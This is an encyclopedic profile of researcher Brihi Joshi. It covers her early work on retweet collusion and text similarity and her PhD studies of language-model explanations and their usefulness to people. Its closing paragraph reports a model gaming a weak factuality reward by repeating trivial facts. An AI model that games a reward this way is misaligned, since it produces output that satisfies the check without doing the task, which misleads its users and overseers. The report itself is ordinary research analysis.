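# Brihi Joshi: education, research and career

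## Education and first research in Delhi, 2018 to 2021

Brihi Joshi is a computer scientist best known for studying the explanations that language models write and whether they help the people who read them. On her home page, where the latest news item is from August 2025, she describes herself as a fifth-year PhD candidate at the University of Southern California (USC). Before she began studying these explanations, she earned a degree in Delhi, worked on several papers on other topics and had a job at a bank.

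### Language models and explanations

A language model is a program trained on text to predict and generate text. During training, it predicts a missing or following word, then adjusts its internal numbers to make that prediction slightly better. After many rounds, it can continue a sentence, answer a question or sort film reviews into positive and negative. Chatbots use large language models, which have billions of these numbers. Reading the numbers does not tell a person why the model gave one answer rather than another.

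In this field, an explanation is anything given to a person to account for a model's output or to help them understand the answer. For example, a model might label the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive. An extractive rationale marks or scores the input words that mattered for the prediction, so it might give "superb" a high score and "drags" a low one. A free-text rationale is written in ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer has a complaint about the story but thinks the performances make up for it." Unlike an extractive rationale, it can include facts that aren't in the input, which helps with questions that need outside knowledge but also lets the model introduce false claims.

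Researchers judge explanations by whether they are plausible, meaning that they convince people, and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model did. These standards are easy to confuse. Suppose a model relies only on the word "acting" because most training reviews containing it happened to be positive. A rationale highlighting "superb" would look right to nearly everyone but misdescribe the model, while most readers would find a faithful rationale, which highlights "acting", odd. The faithfulness of free-text rationales is especially hard to check, because fluent sentences tend to sound plausible and the way a model generates them does not guarantee that they describe the computation behind its answer. An explanation can also be plausible or faithful without being useful to its reader, a problem Joshi took up later.

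### IIIT-Delhi and the market in retweets

Joshi lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT-Delhi). But she signs *Her experience in her own words*, a piece for the institute's blog, as "Btech ECE, Class of 2020", and ECE normally stands for electronics and communication engineering. The blog is the only source for the graduation year. If the degree took the usual four years, she started in 2016 and published her first papers about halfway through.

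The earliest of these, *Generating Clues for Gender based Occupation De-biasing in Text* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2018), came from a collaboration with IBM Research India. It introduced a tool that finds a character's occupation in a story and shows the writer real people of the opposite gender who held that occupation in a chosen place and period.

Her longest line of undergraduate work was three papers on fake popularity on Twitter, written with Tanmoy Chakraborty and others at the institute's Laboratory for Computational Social Systems. Blackmarket retweeting services sell or trade retweets. "Premium" services take money, while "freemium" services also let customers earn credits by retweeting other customers' tweets and spend them on retweets of their own. Dutta, Chetan and colleagues (2018) explained in *Retweet Us, We Will Retweet You* that ordinary fraud detection misses these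 customers because most are real people with real accounts, they retweet some things out of honest interest, and nobody coordinates their timing.

To collect examples, the team opened dummy accounts on four freemium services in February 2018 and spent a month retweeting what other customers had posted there. Human annotators sorted 743 customers into 86 bots, 275 promotional accounts and 382 normal users. The team then described each account with 64 features, such as its age and how many people it followed, and trained standard classifiers on them. The best classifier separated customers from genuine users with a macro F1 score of 0.87 (a measure combining precision and recall, averaged across the classes), compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for existing detectors of bots, fake accounts and synchronised retweeters. The comparison group weakens this result because all 1,000 "genuine" users were researchers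 in machine learning and neighbouring fields, so a classifier could have done fairly well by distinguishing academics from everybody else.

### How CoReRank works

That first method needed labelled examples, which are slow to collect. In *CoReRank*, a paper for the Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), Chetan, Joshi and colleagues (2019) tried to do without them by scoring users and tweets together. Co-author Dutta's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and reasoning collusive activities in online media* (2021), gives the method in full.

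Every user $u$ gets a credibility score $C(u)$ and every tweet $t$ a merit score $M(t)$, both meant to run from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (genuine). The idea is circular on purpose: a tweet has merit if credible users support it, and a user is credible if the tweets they support have merit. Support means a retweet or a quote, and its strength $S(u,t)$ is 0.5 for a retweet and 0.75 for a quote, since quoting takes more effort. With the constants that the team settled on, the two formulas are

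$$M(t) = \frac{0.6\sum_{u} C(u)\,S(u,t) + 0.6\,\pi(t) + 0.3\,\mu_T}{1.5 + n_t}$$

$$C(u) = \frac{0.6\sum_{t} M(t)\,S(u,t) + 0.6\,\pi(u) + 3\,\tau(u) + 0.3\,\mu_U}{4.5 + n_u}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of users who supported the tweet and $n_u$ is the number of tweets the user supported. The starting scores $\pi$ come from Birdnest, an older algorithm for catching fraudulent reviewers, which measures how unusual a user's timing or a tweet's attached text lengths are. The term $\tau(u)$ is the average similarity between the tweets a user supported, which is low for somebody who retweets anything that earns credit. The $\mu$ terms are averages of the starting scores, and they keep users and tweets with little history from getting extreme scores.

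Two tweets with 100 retweets each can have very different merit scores. If the retweeters of the first all have credibility 0.1, the sum is 5, and multiplying by 0.6 and dividing by 101.5 gives a merit of about 0.03. If the retweeters of the second have credibility 0.9, the same calculation gives about 0.27. The other terms add less than 0.01 to either score.

At the start of each round, the algorithm rescales the credibility scores to fill the range from 0 to 1. It then computes merit from credibility and credibility from merit, and repeats until no score changes by more than one in a million. Dutta also sketches a proof that a user's score after $k$ rounds lies within $(3/4)^k$ of its final value. The proof relies on rescaling never widening the gap between two sets of scores, but this kind of rescaling can widen it. The runs, which took 170 seconds on average, are therefore better evidence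 that the method converges.

### What CoReRank detected

The team gathered 1,001 tweets submitted to two services, YouLikeHits and Like4Like, and the users who had supported them. They included four verified users from that group, and the 2,667 accounts those four followed, as genuine users. The full graph contained about 10,000 users and 2.4 million tweets. Three annotators labelled the 7,451 users whose status was unknown and judged 4,732 of them collusive.

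CoReRank had high precision, the share of flagged users who really were collusive. Dutta reports an average precision of 0.817, against 0.221 for Birdnest, the strongest rival by that measure. Nearly all of the first 30 users on CoReRank's list of suspects were collusive. The thesis also reports a 300% improvement in recall, the share of all collusive users that a method finds, but this was a rise from 0.003 to 0.012, and another rival, NDSync, reached 0.010. Recall was probably this low largely because the test counts only the top of a ranked list, while the data contained about 5,000 collusive users. Still, CoReRank in this form produces a short list of very likely offenders and leaves most collusive users unidentified.

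A second version, CoReRank+, adds known labels to the formulas as large bonuses and penalties. It found 89% of collusive users with 93% precision, while the team's 2018 classifier found about 73% with about 72% precision. CoReRank also ranked the tweets submitted to the services with an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.60. When the team removed one component at a time, accuracy fell by 38% without the links between users and tweets, 9% without the timing information and 6.75% without the topics.

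Some of this success may come from how the team built the data. The guidelines for annotators described collusive users as aggressive retweeters and included checking the time between retweets, which CoReRank also uses in its starting scores. For the genuine users, the team assumed that verified users mostly follow genuine people, though Dutta and colleagues had found 31 verified accounts among blackmarket customers a year earlier. The basic method learns without labels, but the team chose its constants by trying thousands of combinations and keeping the most accurate, which requires labels.

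The third paper in the series, *Analyzing and Detecting Collusive Users Involved in Blackmarket Retweeting Activities* (Arora, Dutta and colleagues, 2020), returned to classifying users, this time by merging several kinds of information about each user into a single representation.

### Snap Research and granular similarity

In 2019 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, named Joshi one of its eight Research Scholars. The award included $10,000 and the offer of a paid internship. Joshi recalls that two Snap researchers interviewed her and wanted to see how she reacted to unfamiliar problems. She was the only student selected from India, and she credited her application to her earlier research with Chakraborty and IBM.

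Her paper with three Snap researchers, *The Devil is in the Details* (Joshi, Shah and colleagues, 2020), followed at the computational linguistics conference COLING. Transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, turn a text into a list of numbers called a contextual embedding, in which the numbers for each word depend on the words around it. By 2020 such embeddings led most tests of whether two texts mean similar things. The paper examined whether they did as well when similarity depends on specific details.

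The paper calls a task abstract if it concerns the general subject of two texts, and granular if it concerns fine detail. Two newspaper articles about South Africa's victory in the 2019 Rugby World Cup share both a topic (sports) and an event, while an article on a different match would share only the topic. The team built a set of 3,800 pairs of news articles from 243 English-language sources, and paid crowd workers to judge whether each pair covered the same event and whether it shared a topic. The team also used about 80,000 pairs of software bug reports, where the granular task was to identify reports of the same bug and the abstract task was to identify bugs in the same category.

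The simplest method in the comparison was TF-IDF, a decades-old formula that represents a document by its words, giving more weight to those that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. It doesn't account for meaning, so it treats "car" and "automobile" as no more alike than "car" and "banana". Two other baselines, WME and SIF, combined fixed word vectors that ignore context. The transformers were RoBERTa, Longformer (designed for long documents) and a Sentence Transformer, a RoBERTa model with extra training on sentence similarity. For each pair, the team measured how closely the two representations pointed in the same direction and gave that number to a small classifier. They also trained RoBERTa directly on each task.

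| Task | TF-IDF | RoBERTa | Longformer | Sentence Transformer | RoBERTa trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: same event | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Bugs: same bug | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| News: same topic | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Bugs: same category | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

TF-IDF performed best on both granular tasks, and RoBERTa trained on the task performed best on both abstract ones. TF-IDF probably did well on the granular tasks because names, places and dates identify an event, and it gives the most weight to rare words like these. An embedding trained to capture general meaning may not distinguish them as well.

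Joshi and colleagues then combined the two methods, taking 70% of the similarity score from TF-IDF and 30% from the Sentence Transformer. On news events the combination scored 0.90, which is 36% better than the Sentence Transformer alone and 6% better than TF-IDF alone. On bug reports it scored 0.79, but a combination with only 10% TF-IDF scored 0.56, worse than either method alone.

The large gap appears only in the news data, where the test set had just 53 pairs about the same event and the team had only about 3,100 pairs for training RoBERTa directly. On bug reports, whose titles average fewer than six words, TF-IDF led the best transformer by only 0.04. The result applies to models from 2019 and 2020, which were far smaller than current ones.

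### Music, podcasts and Goldman Sachs

Joshi also worked on audio and music. Her publications page lists a 2020 workshop paper on predicting a podcast's popularity from text, and another from that year comparing the emotions listeners perceive in Hindustani classical music with those it makes them feel. The computer science bibliography dblp lists her 2022 paper with Chakraborty on transcribing beatboxing.

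None of this early work concerns explanations of model outputs. Some of it hints at her later interests, such as the IBM tool, which gives a writer evidence and leaves the decision to the writer, but that connection is an inference from the papers. The experiments in the COLING paper by Joshi and colleagues involve no individual users, so its listing under "User Modeling & Personalization" on Snap's research site should not be given much weight.

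Before her PhD, Joshi worked as an analyst with the Regulatory Engineering team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Her home page gives no dates for the job. In *Ph.D. Student Named Apple Scholar for Human-Centered LLM Research*, an interview for USC's engineering school, Hsu (2024) describes her as a third-year student in April 2024. That implies she started at USC in 2021, so she probably held the job during the year or so after graduation.

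When Hsu asked why she had decided to pursue a PhD, Joshi said she had worked as a software engineer for a while. She considered the work important, since much of what people use every day depends on engineering, but said, "I just didn't feel the excitement". She felt "constrained in what we could think and invent", and saw academia as a place to think about things no one had thought about before. She did not name her employer, but her home page lists only one job between her degree and the PhD, at Goldman Sachs.

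## The start of the PhD and the work with Aaron Chan and Meta AI

According to an older news item on her home page, Joshi started her PhD at USC in August 2021 with Xiang Ren as her adviser. Ren leads the Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Lab, which describes its work as machine learning that needs few human labels, language processing that draws on background knowledge, and reasoning. Her other adviser, Swabha Swayamdipta, brought the Data, Interpretability, Language and Learning (DILL) Lab to USC a year after Joshi arrived. Its topics include the systematic errors of language models and what a dataset reveals about the models trained on it. On January 12, 2023, the DILL Lab welcomed Joshi as its latest PhD student, "now both at INK and DILL labs". By then she had released three papers on explanations with Ren, none of which lists Swayamdipta as an author.

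No source gives her reason for taking up explanations. The closest is her remark to Hsu that much of her group's research since large language models appeared had been about understanding how these models work. The lab was already working on explanations. Ren had coauthored a 2020 paper that used them to make hate speech detectors less dependent on the names of social groups, and Aaron Chan, an older PhD student, was developing ways to extract rationales from models. She probably took up the subject through Ren and Chan, but that is an inference.

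Joshi describes *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) as her first work as a PhD student, and it is also the first paper on explanations in her publication list. *ER-TEST* examined whether training a model to rely on the words that people consider important helps the model handle unfamiliar data. The paper appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. Joshi shares first authorship with Chan and Ziyi Liu, then a master's student in the lab.

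### How explanation regularization works

Ordinary training corrects a model only for its answers. A film-review classifier that relies on the word "acting" may get nearly all its training reviews right, so little pushes it towards better evidence. Explanation regularization adds a penalty for disagreement between the machine rationale (the words the model relied on) and a human rationale (the words a person would mark). Training then tries to minimize the sum

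$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Phi(\hat{r}, \dot{r})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures errors in the answers. The machine rationale $\hat{r}$ gives each word a score from 0 to 1, and the human rationale $\dot{r}$ is normally 1 for each marked word and 0 for the rest. The function $\Phi$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, which the team fixed at 1. One choice of $\Phi$ is the mean absolute error, the average gap per word:

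$$\Phi_{\text{MAE}}(\hat{r}, \dot{r}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\hat{r}_t - \dot{r}_t|$$

If a person marks only "superb" in "the acting is superb", the human rationale is (0, 0, 0, 1). A model that relies on "acting" might have scores of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3), which give a penalty of 0.45. If training shifts the scores to (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9), the penalty falls to 0.125, even though the model predicts "positive" both times.

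The team obtained machine rationales in three ways. A gradient method estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and an attention method uses the weights the model's last layer gives to the words. UNIREX, from earlier work led by Chan, trains a model to score each word. None of these guarantees a faithful rationale, so a model could in principle learn to produce better-looking scores while still using the shortcut. Better answers on new data would be evidence against that.

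### Tests on other data

Most earlier studies had tested explanation regularization on held-out examples from the training dataset. Such examples tend to contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on "acting" will probably score well on them too. ER-Test therefore adds three kinds of test:

- **Unseen datasets** pose the same task on different material. For sentiment analysis, the team trained models on short film reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews.
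- **Contrast sets** contain real examples with small edits that alter the meaning, such as changing "big dog" to "small dog". A model passes only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right, and the share it passes is its consistency.
- **Functional tests** use artificial sentences to check one ability at a time, such as coping with typos, negation or changed place names.

The other main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team trained on the e-SNLI dataset and used MNLI as the unseen dataset. In all the experiments, they used BigBird-Base, a transformer built for long texts, and averaged the results of three training runs. The results in the table use mean absolute error as the penalty.

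| Test | No regularization | Gradient rationales | Attention rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (as in training) | 94.2 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 90.7 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Film review contrast set (consistency) | 73.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Inference, e-SNLI (as in training) | 76.2 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Inference, MNLI | 46.2 | 52.4 | 50.3 |
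| Inference contrast set (consistency) | 16.8 | 17.5 | 18.0 |

Regularization made almost no difference on short film reviews. The team also found no significant gain on e-SNLI, though some scores rose by nearly three points. The clear gains came on other data, but the largest of them are less certain than they look, because the unregularized model's score on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs. On inference, even the best version scored below 20% on consistency.

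In the functional tests, gradient rationales lowered the average failure rate with nearly every penalty. For instance, failures fell from 60% to about 40% on sentiment examples edited from negative to positive. Attention rationales gave mixed results, and UNIREX rationales did worse than no regularization, perhaps because the team had not trained UNIREX to be faithful.

Joshi and colleagues compared six versions of $\Phi$ and found that mean absolute error worked best overall on unseen sentiment data, while no version was consistently best on inference. This comparison is hard to interpret. With the team's settings, Huber loss is always half of mean squared error. The paper's formulas for binary cross-entropy and KL divergence are also identical when a human rationale contains only zeros and ones. Yet with UNIREX rationales, these two scored 75% and 91% on long film reviews, so either the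 code differs from the formulas or the training was very unstable.

### Which rationales to collect

Asking people to mark words in every training example is expensive, so the team tried cheaper options. One was to build rationales automatically from two published lists of emotional words, about 170,000 entries in total. With gradient rationales and mean absolute error, the word lists did about as well as individual annotations on unseen datasets, and raised consistency on the film review contrast set from 81.5% to 83.5%. They did poorly on the functional tests, where only one of six combinations beat the unregularized model. A fixed list treats "superb" the same way even when it follows "not".

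Annotating only some of the examples also worked on some tests. The best strategy was to annotate examples in which even the model's top-scoring words had low scores. With 5% of the examples annotated this way, the model scored 96.5% on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% when all of them were annotated. But annotating 15% or 50% gave worse results than 5%, and the team could not explain why. On the functional tests, only full annotation beat the unregularized model.

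The team timed 178 crowd workers on 200 film reviews. Choosing a label took 141 seconds on average, marking the words that supported a given label took 110, and doing both took 263. The team then simulated different time budgets, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews. On average, 30 minutes of marking words improved results on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews.

That is a striking ratio, but 30 minutes was enough for only 16 rationales, so the result depends on a very small sample and three training runs. The advantage also disappeared with more annotation time. After 48 hours, consistency on the contrast set was 77% with new labels, 79% with new labels and rationales, and 73% with rationales alone. The figure for rationales alone was the same as after 24 hours, probably because 48 hours was enough time for 1,556 rationales and there were only 1,000 reviews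 to annotate. Marking words therefore looks most useful for people who already have labelled data but have little time.

The team acknowledged that contrast sets and functional tests take a lot of work to build and exist for few tasks, so they used existing ones, made from different datasets than those in the rest of the study. Contrast sets are also hard to make for tasks that label every word, such as finding names in a text. The three kinds of test cover only some of the ways new data can differ.

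### XMD: correcting a model through its explanations

ER-Test collects human rationales once, before training, when nobody knows which shortcuts the model will learn. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets people respond to a model's actual mistakes. A user uploads a text classifier and its training data, and a web page highlights the words behind each prediction. If a hate speech detector relies on the word "muslims", the user can click to remove it in one example or throughout the dataset. Removing a word sets its target score to 0, and adding a word sets its score to 1. The tool then retrains the model with explanation regularization, and the user can download the corrected version.

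The abstract reports improvements of up to 18% on unfamiliar data. The largest gain in the paper's results tables is on long film reviews, from 82.0% to 94.5%, or about 15% in relative terms. Some of that gain is probably due to a weak starting point, since the same kind of model averaged 89.8% on this dataset in ER-Test. These accuracy tests used feedback simulated from existing annotations and a list of group names. Two graduate students used the tool in a timing test and needed about 60 seconds per example, compared with 110 seconds for marking words from scratch.

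For hate speech, no setting improved accuracy on all three unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the corrected model treats groups more fairly. ER-Test had measured fairness by comparing how often models wrongly flagged posts mentioning particular groups with how often they wrongly flagged posts in general. In its tests, the two penalties that XMD offers, mean squared error and mean absolute error, widened the gap between these rates on every dataset. A looser penalty, which only requires important words to score higher than unimportant ones, roughly halved it. The two papers built their human rationales differently, so XMD might not have the same problem, but Lee and colleagues did not report this measure.

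### KNIFE: learning from written rationales

Training on free-text rationales poses a different difficulty. A rationale for the correct answer usually gives the answer away, so a model can use one during training but not when answering new questions. *KNIFE* (Chan, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by training two models. A "teacher" learns to answer questions using both the question and the rationale. A "student" receives only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's hidden states, the internal numbers that the teacher computes for each word. The part of the teacher that produces the answer has no direct access to the rationale, so any useful information in the rationale has to pass through the hidden states for the question, which the student can copy.

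In most tests the student was as large as the teacher, so its gains could not come from copying a bigger model. With 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), KNIFE raised accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Performance fell sharply when the team shuffled the rationales between questions, which suggests that their content mattered.

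The method failed on two other datasets. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.1% on ECQA and barely changed on QuaRTz. Chan and colleagues attributed this to the human-written rationales in those datasets, which often just rephrased the question and answer and so taught the model very little.

### Aaron Chan and the coauthors at Meta AI

Chan was a joint first author of ER-Test and KNIFE and a coauthor of XMD. In October 2022, Joshi, Chan and Ren won an Alexa award for fairness in AI for a proposal on using explanations to refine models. According to the INK Lab's alumni list, which includes departures up to spring 2026, Chan was a PhD student there from fall 2017 to fall 2022 and is now a researcher at Sahara AI.

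ER-Test lists Facebook email addresses for three of its coauthors, Shaoliang Nie, Maziar Sanjabi and Hamed Firooz, and its acknowledgements include collaborators at Meta AI. The ACL Anthology, a catalogue of language-processing papers, lists the same three as Chan's coauthors on UNIREX, which ER-Test builds on. Joshi's connection to them therefore probably came through Chan or Ren. Nie and Qifan Wang, another Meta AI researcher, also worked on the 2023 study of whether rationales help people. XMD's industry coauthors were from Sony.

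Joshi wrote these papers with researchers at Meta, but they do not show that she worked there. Her home page lists internships at Amazon and Apple but none at Meta.

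## Do free-text rationales help people? The 2023 study and what followed

In her 2024 interview with Hsu, Joshi used the question "Is Australia bigger than the United States?" to explain one of her studies. People who don't know the answer have to guess. They then read a language model's explanation, which gives Australia's area as 7.7 million square kilometres and that of the United States as 9.8 million. If the explanation is useful, they can now answer correctly.

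Joshi told Hsu that everyone calls ChatGPT great, and asked what it is great for, who uses it and whether it helps them. She saw "a big research gap" here, and wanted to measure how useful language models are and then make them more useful.

### How the study defined usefulness

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, turned the example into a definition of human utility. A person answers a question, reads a rationale and answers again. The rationale then falls into one of three categories:

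- **Useful:** the first answer was wrong and the second is right.
- **Not useful:** the second answer is wrong, whatever the first one was.
- **Unsure:** both answers are right.

If someone guesses that Australia is bigger, then changes their answer after reading a rationale that gives the two areas, the rationale counts as "useful". If they had said from the start that Australia is smaller, the same rationale would count as "unsure", because they may have already known the answer.

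Joshi and Ziyi Liu shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared at ACL, a major language-processing conference. The team used two datasets that KNIFE also used: StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, and OpenBookQA, which has science questions. They avoided tasks that people already do better than models, since people would learn little from a rationale on those tasks.

The rationales came from three self-rationalizing models, which output an answer and a free-text rationale for it. The team prompted GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) with six worked examples, trained T5-large (770 million) on the full training set, and trained T5-3B (3 billion) on 128 examples. Five crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test answered each question before and after reading a rationale, and the team used the majority answer.

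### Accurate models, unhelpful rationales

On StrategyQA, 17.83% of the rationales were classed as useful, 35.00% as not useful and 47.16% as unsure. Results were worse on OpenBookQA, with 15.26% useful and 54.88% not useful. The table gives the StrategyQA percentages for each model. Its last column adds the useful and unsure shares, which together cover every case where people ended with the right answer.

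| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | People right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.04 | 20.30 | 25.76 | 53.93 | 74.2 |
| T5-3B | 56.70 | 18.12 | 35.15 | 46.72 | 64.8 |
| T5-large | 67.03 | 15.06 | 44.10 | 40.82 | 55.9 |

T5-large answered the most questions correctly but wrote the least helpful rationales. People who read them did worse than the model itself, while people who read GPT-3's rationales did better than GPT-3.

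The same mismatch appeared for individual questions. The team measured the association with Theil's U, which ranges from 0, when knowing one variable doesn't help predict another, to 1, when it predicts the other perfectly. U between the correctness of a model's answer and the utility of its rationale was only 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA. Similarity to a human-written rationale was an equally poor predictor of utility.

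Workers also rated the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties, such as grammar, factual validity and whether the rationale gave away the answer. No single property predicted utility well. The pair with the largest positive effect was good grammar and giving away the answer, which makes sense but offers little guidance for teaching. The abstract highlights conciseness and novelty, but the evidence for them is weak because together they had an estimated effect of 0.169 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

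### Problems with the measure

The "not useful" category includes both cases where a reader changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the rationale and cases where the reader was wrong both times. Joshi and colleagues often describe the whole category as misleading, but their results don't separate the two. We therefore can't tell whether rationales helped on balance. Across the three models, people answered 65% of StrategyQA questions correctly after reading the rationales. Their accuracy beforehand could have been anywhere from 47% to 82%, depending on how many right answers they changed to wrong ones.

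The "unsure" category probably includes some rationales that did help. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether gorillas fight with panda bears, and the rationale is that gorillas are native to Africa and pandas to China. A reader who had guessed "no" would now have a good reason for that answer, but the rationale gets no credit. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they wanted to count only cases where the rationale alone was responsible for the right answer.

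Even that is hard to guarantee with yes-or-no questions. Someone who guessed at random twice would go from wrong to right a quarter of the time, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a rationale. People rarely change their answers at random, so this doesn't mean the rationales were worse than nothing, but some of the "useful" cases may be lucky second guesses. The paper suggests studying tasks where people cannot guess.

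A rationale can also be useful without being true. One that the paper lists as useful helped people work out that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, even though it wrongly dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. The instructions may have encouraged workers to trust such explanations. They told workers to use the explanations, and one example showed a worker switching to "yes" because an explanation implied that surgery can prevent an existential crisis. People reading without such instructions might be more sceptical, which would reduce both the help and the harm.

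Taking the majority vote of five workers also hides differences between readers. Joshi told Hsu that ChatGPT should explain why the sky is blue differently to a physicist, a layperson and a child. She took up this idea in her later work on ELI-Why.

### Related questions and GEN-U

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, the team looked for an automatic substitute. They started from the idea that a good rationale should also help with related questions, and used three kinds:

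- **Rephrased questions** ask the same thing in other words.
- **Counterfactual questions** use the same facts but have the opposite answer. "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" becomes a question about whether the Kremlin is bigger.
- **Similar-reasoning questions** reuse a step of the argument or change what it is about. A question about fruits rich in vitamin C becomes one about oranges.

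GPT-3 drafted these questions and crowdworkers checked them, leaving 2,608 for the test set. People then answered them while looking at the rationale for the original question. On rephrased questions, they were right 72% of the time with useful rationales and 24% with ones that weren't. This gap is largely expected, since a rephrased question has the same answer as the original. On similar-reasoning questions, the figures were 46% and 39%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. With useful rationales written by people, accuracy on these questions was 74%, so rationales can help people answer questions that need similar reasoning, but the models' rationales helped little.

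GEN-U replaces the human reader with two small language models. One answers the related questions without the rationale and the other answers them with it. Each related question $i$ gets a score $s_i$, and GEN-U is the most common score among the $n$ questions:

$$\text{GEN-U} = \underset{i=1,\dots,n}{\operatorname{mode}}\; s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong without the rationale, right with it} \\ 0 & \text{right both times} \\ -1 & \text{wrong with the rationale} \end{cases}$$

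Suppose the Australia rationale has five related questions. With the rationale, the models' answers change from wrong to right on three questions, stay right on one, and change from right to wrong on one. The scores are 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1, so GEN-U is 1.

Now suppose the rationale corrects two answers and the other three are wrong both times. The scores are 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, so GEN-U is −1, even though the rationale helped twice and did no harm. The score therefore has the same flaw as the "not useful" category.

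GEN-U's correlation with human utility was 0.227, much higher than the 0.035 for the model's accuracy. Even so, the score removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty about which category a rationale belongs to. Joshi and colleagues call the correlation low and say that training for human utility first needs a more accurate score. They also note that the method isn't fully automatic, because people still had to check the related questions.

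### Retraining T5-large

The team nevertheless used GEN-U to retrain T5-large with an existing algorithm called Quark. The model writes new rationales, and the algorithm sorts them into groups by score and gives each group a tag. The model then learns what kind of text goes with each tag, so a user can request the highest-scoring kind by supplying the top tag.

After retraining, the share of rationales that were useful rose from 15.06% to 17.01%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.10% to 40.20%. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.03% to 65.06%. The test set had 458 questions, so these changes amount to about nine more useful rationales, 18 fewer that were not useful and nine fewer correct answers. The paper reports no significance test. Agreement among workers was low for T5-large (0.24, where 1 is perfect), so a difference of nine rationales could easily be noise.

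The retraining therefore shows at most a small effect. The finding that accuracy is a poor guide to helpfulness has better support, because it held for both datasets. But all three models predate ChatGPT, so the 17.83% figure is not an estimate for current models.

### MaRio: rewarding several qualities at once

A single reward had produced little improvement, and the next project used several. Sahana Ramnath, another PhD student in Ren's group and a coauthor of the 2023 study, led the project. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MaRio, a method for teaching a small model to write better rationales. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

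MaRio rewards three qualities of a rationale, as well as a correct answer:

- **Plausibility** here means that the rationale makes sense on its own, which is narrower than convincing a reader. A model trained to judge commonsense statements scores it from 0 to 1.
- **Consistency** means that the rationale supports the correct answer. The score is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer with the rationale, minus the probability it gives without it. A rationale that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.3.
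- **Diversity** means that the rationale doesn't repeat itself. The score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique.

To train MaRio, the team first uses a larger model, a later version of GPT-3, to write five rationales for each training question, and keeps those that lead to the right answer. The team then trains T5-large to imitate these rationales and improves it with an extended version of Quark. Each quality has its own set of tags, so one rationale might have a top tag for diversity and a low one for plausibility. When the finished model answers new questions, it receives the top tag for every quality. The "classic" version of MaRio introduces all the tags at once, while the "additive" version introduces them one quality at a time.

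The table compares the better version of MaRio on each dataset with a T5-large model trained only to imitate GPT-3. The last column shows how often at least two of three annotators preferred MaRio's rationale, when they could also choose the other model's, both or neither. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy, imitation only | Accuracy, MaRio | Preferred MaRio's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
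| StrategyQA | 57.6 | 65.1 | 83.2 |
| QuaRel | 77.0 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| NumerSense | 46.2 | 55.3 | 67.4 |
| QASC | 58.6 | 60.2 | 66.6 |

The gains in accuracy look largest where the imitating model was weak. On StrategyQA, the T5-large in the 2023 study had already reached 67.0% on the same test questions after training on human-written rationales, and MaRio did not improve on that result. With MaRio, average plausibility on StrategyQA rose only from 0.33 to 0.39.

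The preference results are more impressive and support the earlier finding about accuracy. On OpenBookQA, Ramnath and colleagues also trained a model only on those of its own rationales that led to correct answers. It was almost as accurate as MaRio, but annotators preferred MaRio's rationales on 70% of questions and the other model's on 23%.

However, the annotators saw the correct answer before choosing which rationale explained it better, so they didn't have to use either one to find it. A rationale could win this comparison without helping someone who doesn't know the answer. The paper lists human utility as future work.

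### Shortcuts under a weak reward

Ramnath and colleagues also tried to reward factual correctness, which matters for StrategyQA's questions about history and geography. A dedicated fact-checking system was too slow, so they asked a larger language model whether each rationale was true. T5-large soon learned to score well by repeating simple facts, such as "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." in response to a question about whether a snow leopard can swim.

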